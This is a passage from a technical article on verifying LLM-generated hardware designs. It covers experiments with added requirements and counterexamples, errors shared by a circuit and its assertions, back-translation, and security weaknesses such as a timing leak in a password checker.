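| With added requirements | 22.2% | 45.9% | 72.8% |
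| With counterexamples as well | 43.3% | 62.6% | 75.8% |

All five LLMs in this experiment improved on all three sets. Giving DeepSeek-V4 counterexamples but no added requirements raised its OR1200 score from 12.2% to 18.1%. The full method raised it to 40.2%, so writing out the missing details mattered more than the repairs alone.

The added requirements can also mislead the LLM. In one divider, a requirement about matching operand widths led it to cut off part of the remainder too early, which made the quotient wrong. The model checker caught that error because the assertions reflected a different reading of the circuit. It can't catch a mistake shared by the circuit and the assertions, and Tan and colleagues don't report how many circuits satisfied every assertion but failed the official tests.

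### When the circuit and the specification share a mistake

Suppose the description of an arbiter includes the sentence "requests are served in order". The designer means the order of arrival. An LLM takes it to mean the order of the client numbers and writes both of these lines:

```verilog
assign g2 = r2 & ~r1;
assert property (@(posedge clk) r1 && r2 |-> g1 && !g2);
```

The proof succeeds even though client 2 can wait forever. The assertion isn't vacuous and catches planted bugs, but nothing inside the loop can reveal the error, because the LLM made it before writing either line. Refinement with Dafny contracts has the same weakness if an LLM writes the contract.

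Agreement between the two readings is stronger evidence that they are right when they are independent. Suppose each reading is wrong 20% of the time, with four equally likely mistakes. Two independent readings are both right 64% of the time and make the same mistake 1% of the time, so about 1.5% of their agreements are wrong. If the second reading always repeats the first, they always agree, and 20% of their agreements are wrong.

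A model that writes assertions from the circuit interprets the specification less independently. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a faulty circuit along with the specification. On some small designs it found more bugs than it did with the specification alone, apparently because it detected the contradiction between the two. It found far fewer on larger designs, such as the openMSP430 processor, and the team suggests that it based its assertions on the faulty code.

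**Back-translation** turns the formal specification back into English and compares the result with the original description. It works best if the translator hasn't seen the original. In the example, "client 1 always goes first" would alert the designer to the error, while "requests are served in order" would hide it. *SpecLoop* (2026) starts from an existing circuit instead. One LLM call describes the circuit, another rebuilds it from that description alone, and an equivalence checker compares the two circuits. A mismatch can mean that the description is unclear or that the second call misread it. A match is better evidence, but two calls to similar models may make the same guess about something the description leaves out.

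Using independent models to write the specification and the circuit should lead to fewer shared mistakes than calling one model twice. How many fewer is an open question, because *Natural Synthesis* and Tan and colleagues each used one model for both tasks. Separate models may still favour the same reading of an ambiguous sentence if they were trained on similar text.

Comparing different designs generated from the same description can expose ambiguity in it. If ten circuits show several behaviours, as in the RTLLM tasks, an equivalence checker can find an input for which two of them produce different outputs. For the arbiter, the question to the designer would be "If client 2 is already waiting when client 1 makes a request, who goes next?" This is much easier to answer than whether a formula is right. CorrectBench, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, applies a related idea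 to testbenches. It runs a testbench on many imperfect LLM-written designs, and if nearly all of them fail the same scenario, the testbench is the most likely source of the error. Neither method helps when every design contains the same misreading of the description.

**Human review** is the only one of these checks that can use what the designer meant but didn't write. This is a good reason to keep the formal specification, even though it didn't help Gemini design circuits. Reviewers would probably do better with a few example runs next to each formula, especially runs that the formula forbids. The problem with the formula for client order, for instance, is easy to miss without an example that shows client 2 waiting.

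### Requirements nobody wrote down

Even a perfect translation covers only what the description contains. This matters most for security, because a circuit can meet every requirement in its description and also do something harmful.

Gadde, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *All Artificial, Less Intelligence*, wrote 30 design prompts around ten known hardware weaknesses and had four early LLMs, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer each one 500 times. The team used JasperGold to check the resulting 60,000 designs, a dataset called ReFormAI, against properties that they had written and a second person had reviewed. About 60% failed. In one task, the last register was reserved for future use. The secure version returned 0 when read, while the faulty one stored and returned whatever an attacker had written there. The models are long obsolete, and a design could fail because of an ordinary functional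 error, so the 60% figure is of little use for judging current LLMs. A more lasting problem, which Gadde and colleagues point out, is that a design could pass their security properties and still not work.

LLMs can now help write such properties. LASSO, a later system covered in the survey by Liu and colleagues, draws on lists of known weaknesses and filters out vacuous properties before using the rest. It averaged 88% coverage and found five bugs in the design from the 2024 Hack@DAC contest, in which teams search a chip design for security flaws. Liu and colleagues don't report how many bugs LASSO missed.

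Some weaknesses can't be expressed as an ordinary assertion. One of the ReFormAI tasks is a password checker that receives the password in four blocks. Suppose each block is one byte and the circuit rejects a password at the first wrong byte. It accepts only the right password, so it satisfies the obvious specification. But an attacker who measures the time until rejection learns how many bytes were right, and can find the password in at most 1,024 guesses instead of about 4.3 billion. No single run violates the specification, and the leak appears only when someone compares two runs with different wrong passwords. Requiring every answer to take exactly four blocks would close the leak, and a model checker could easily prove that a circuit meets this requirement, but an engineer would have to think of it first.
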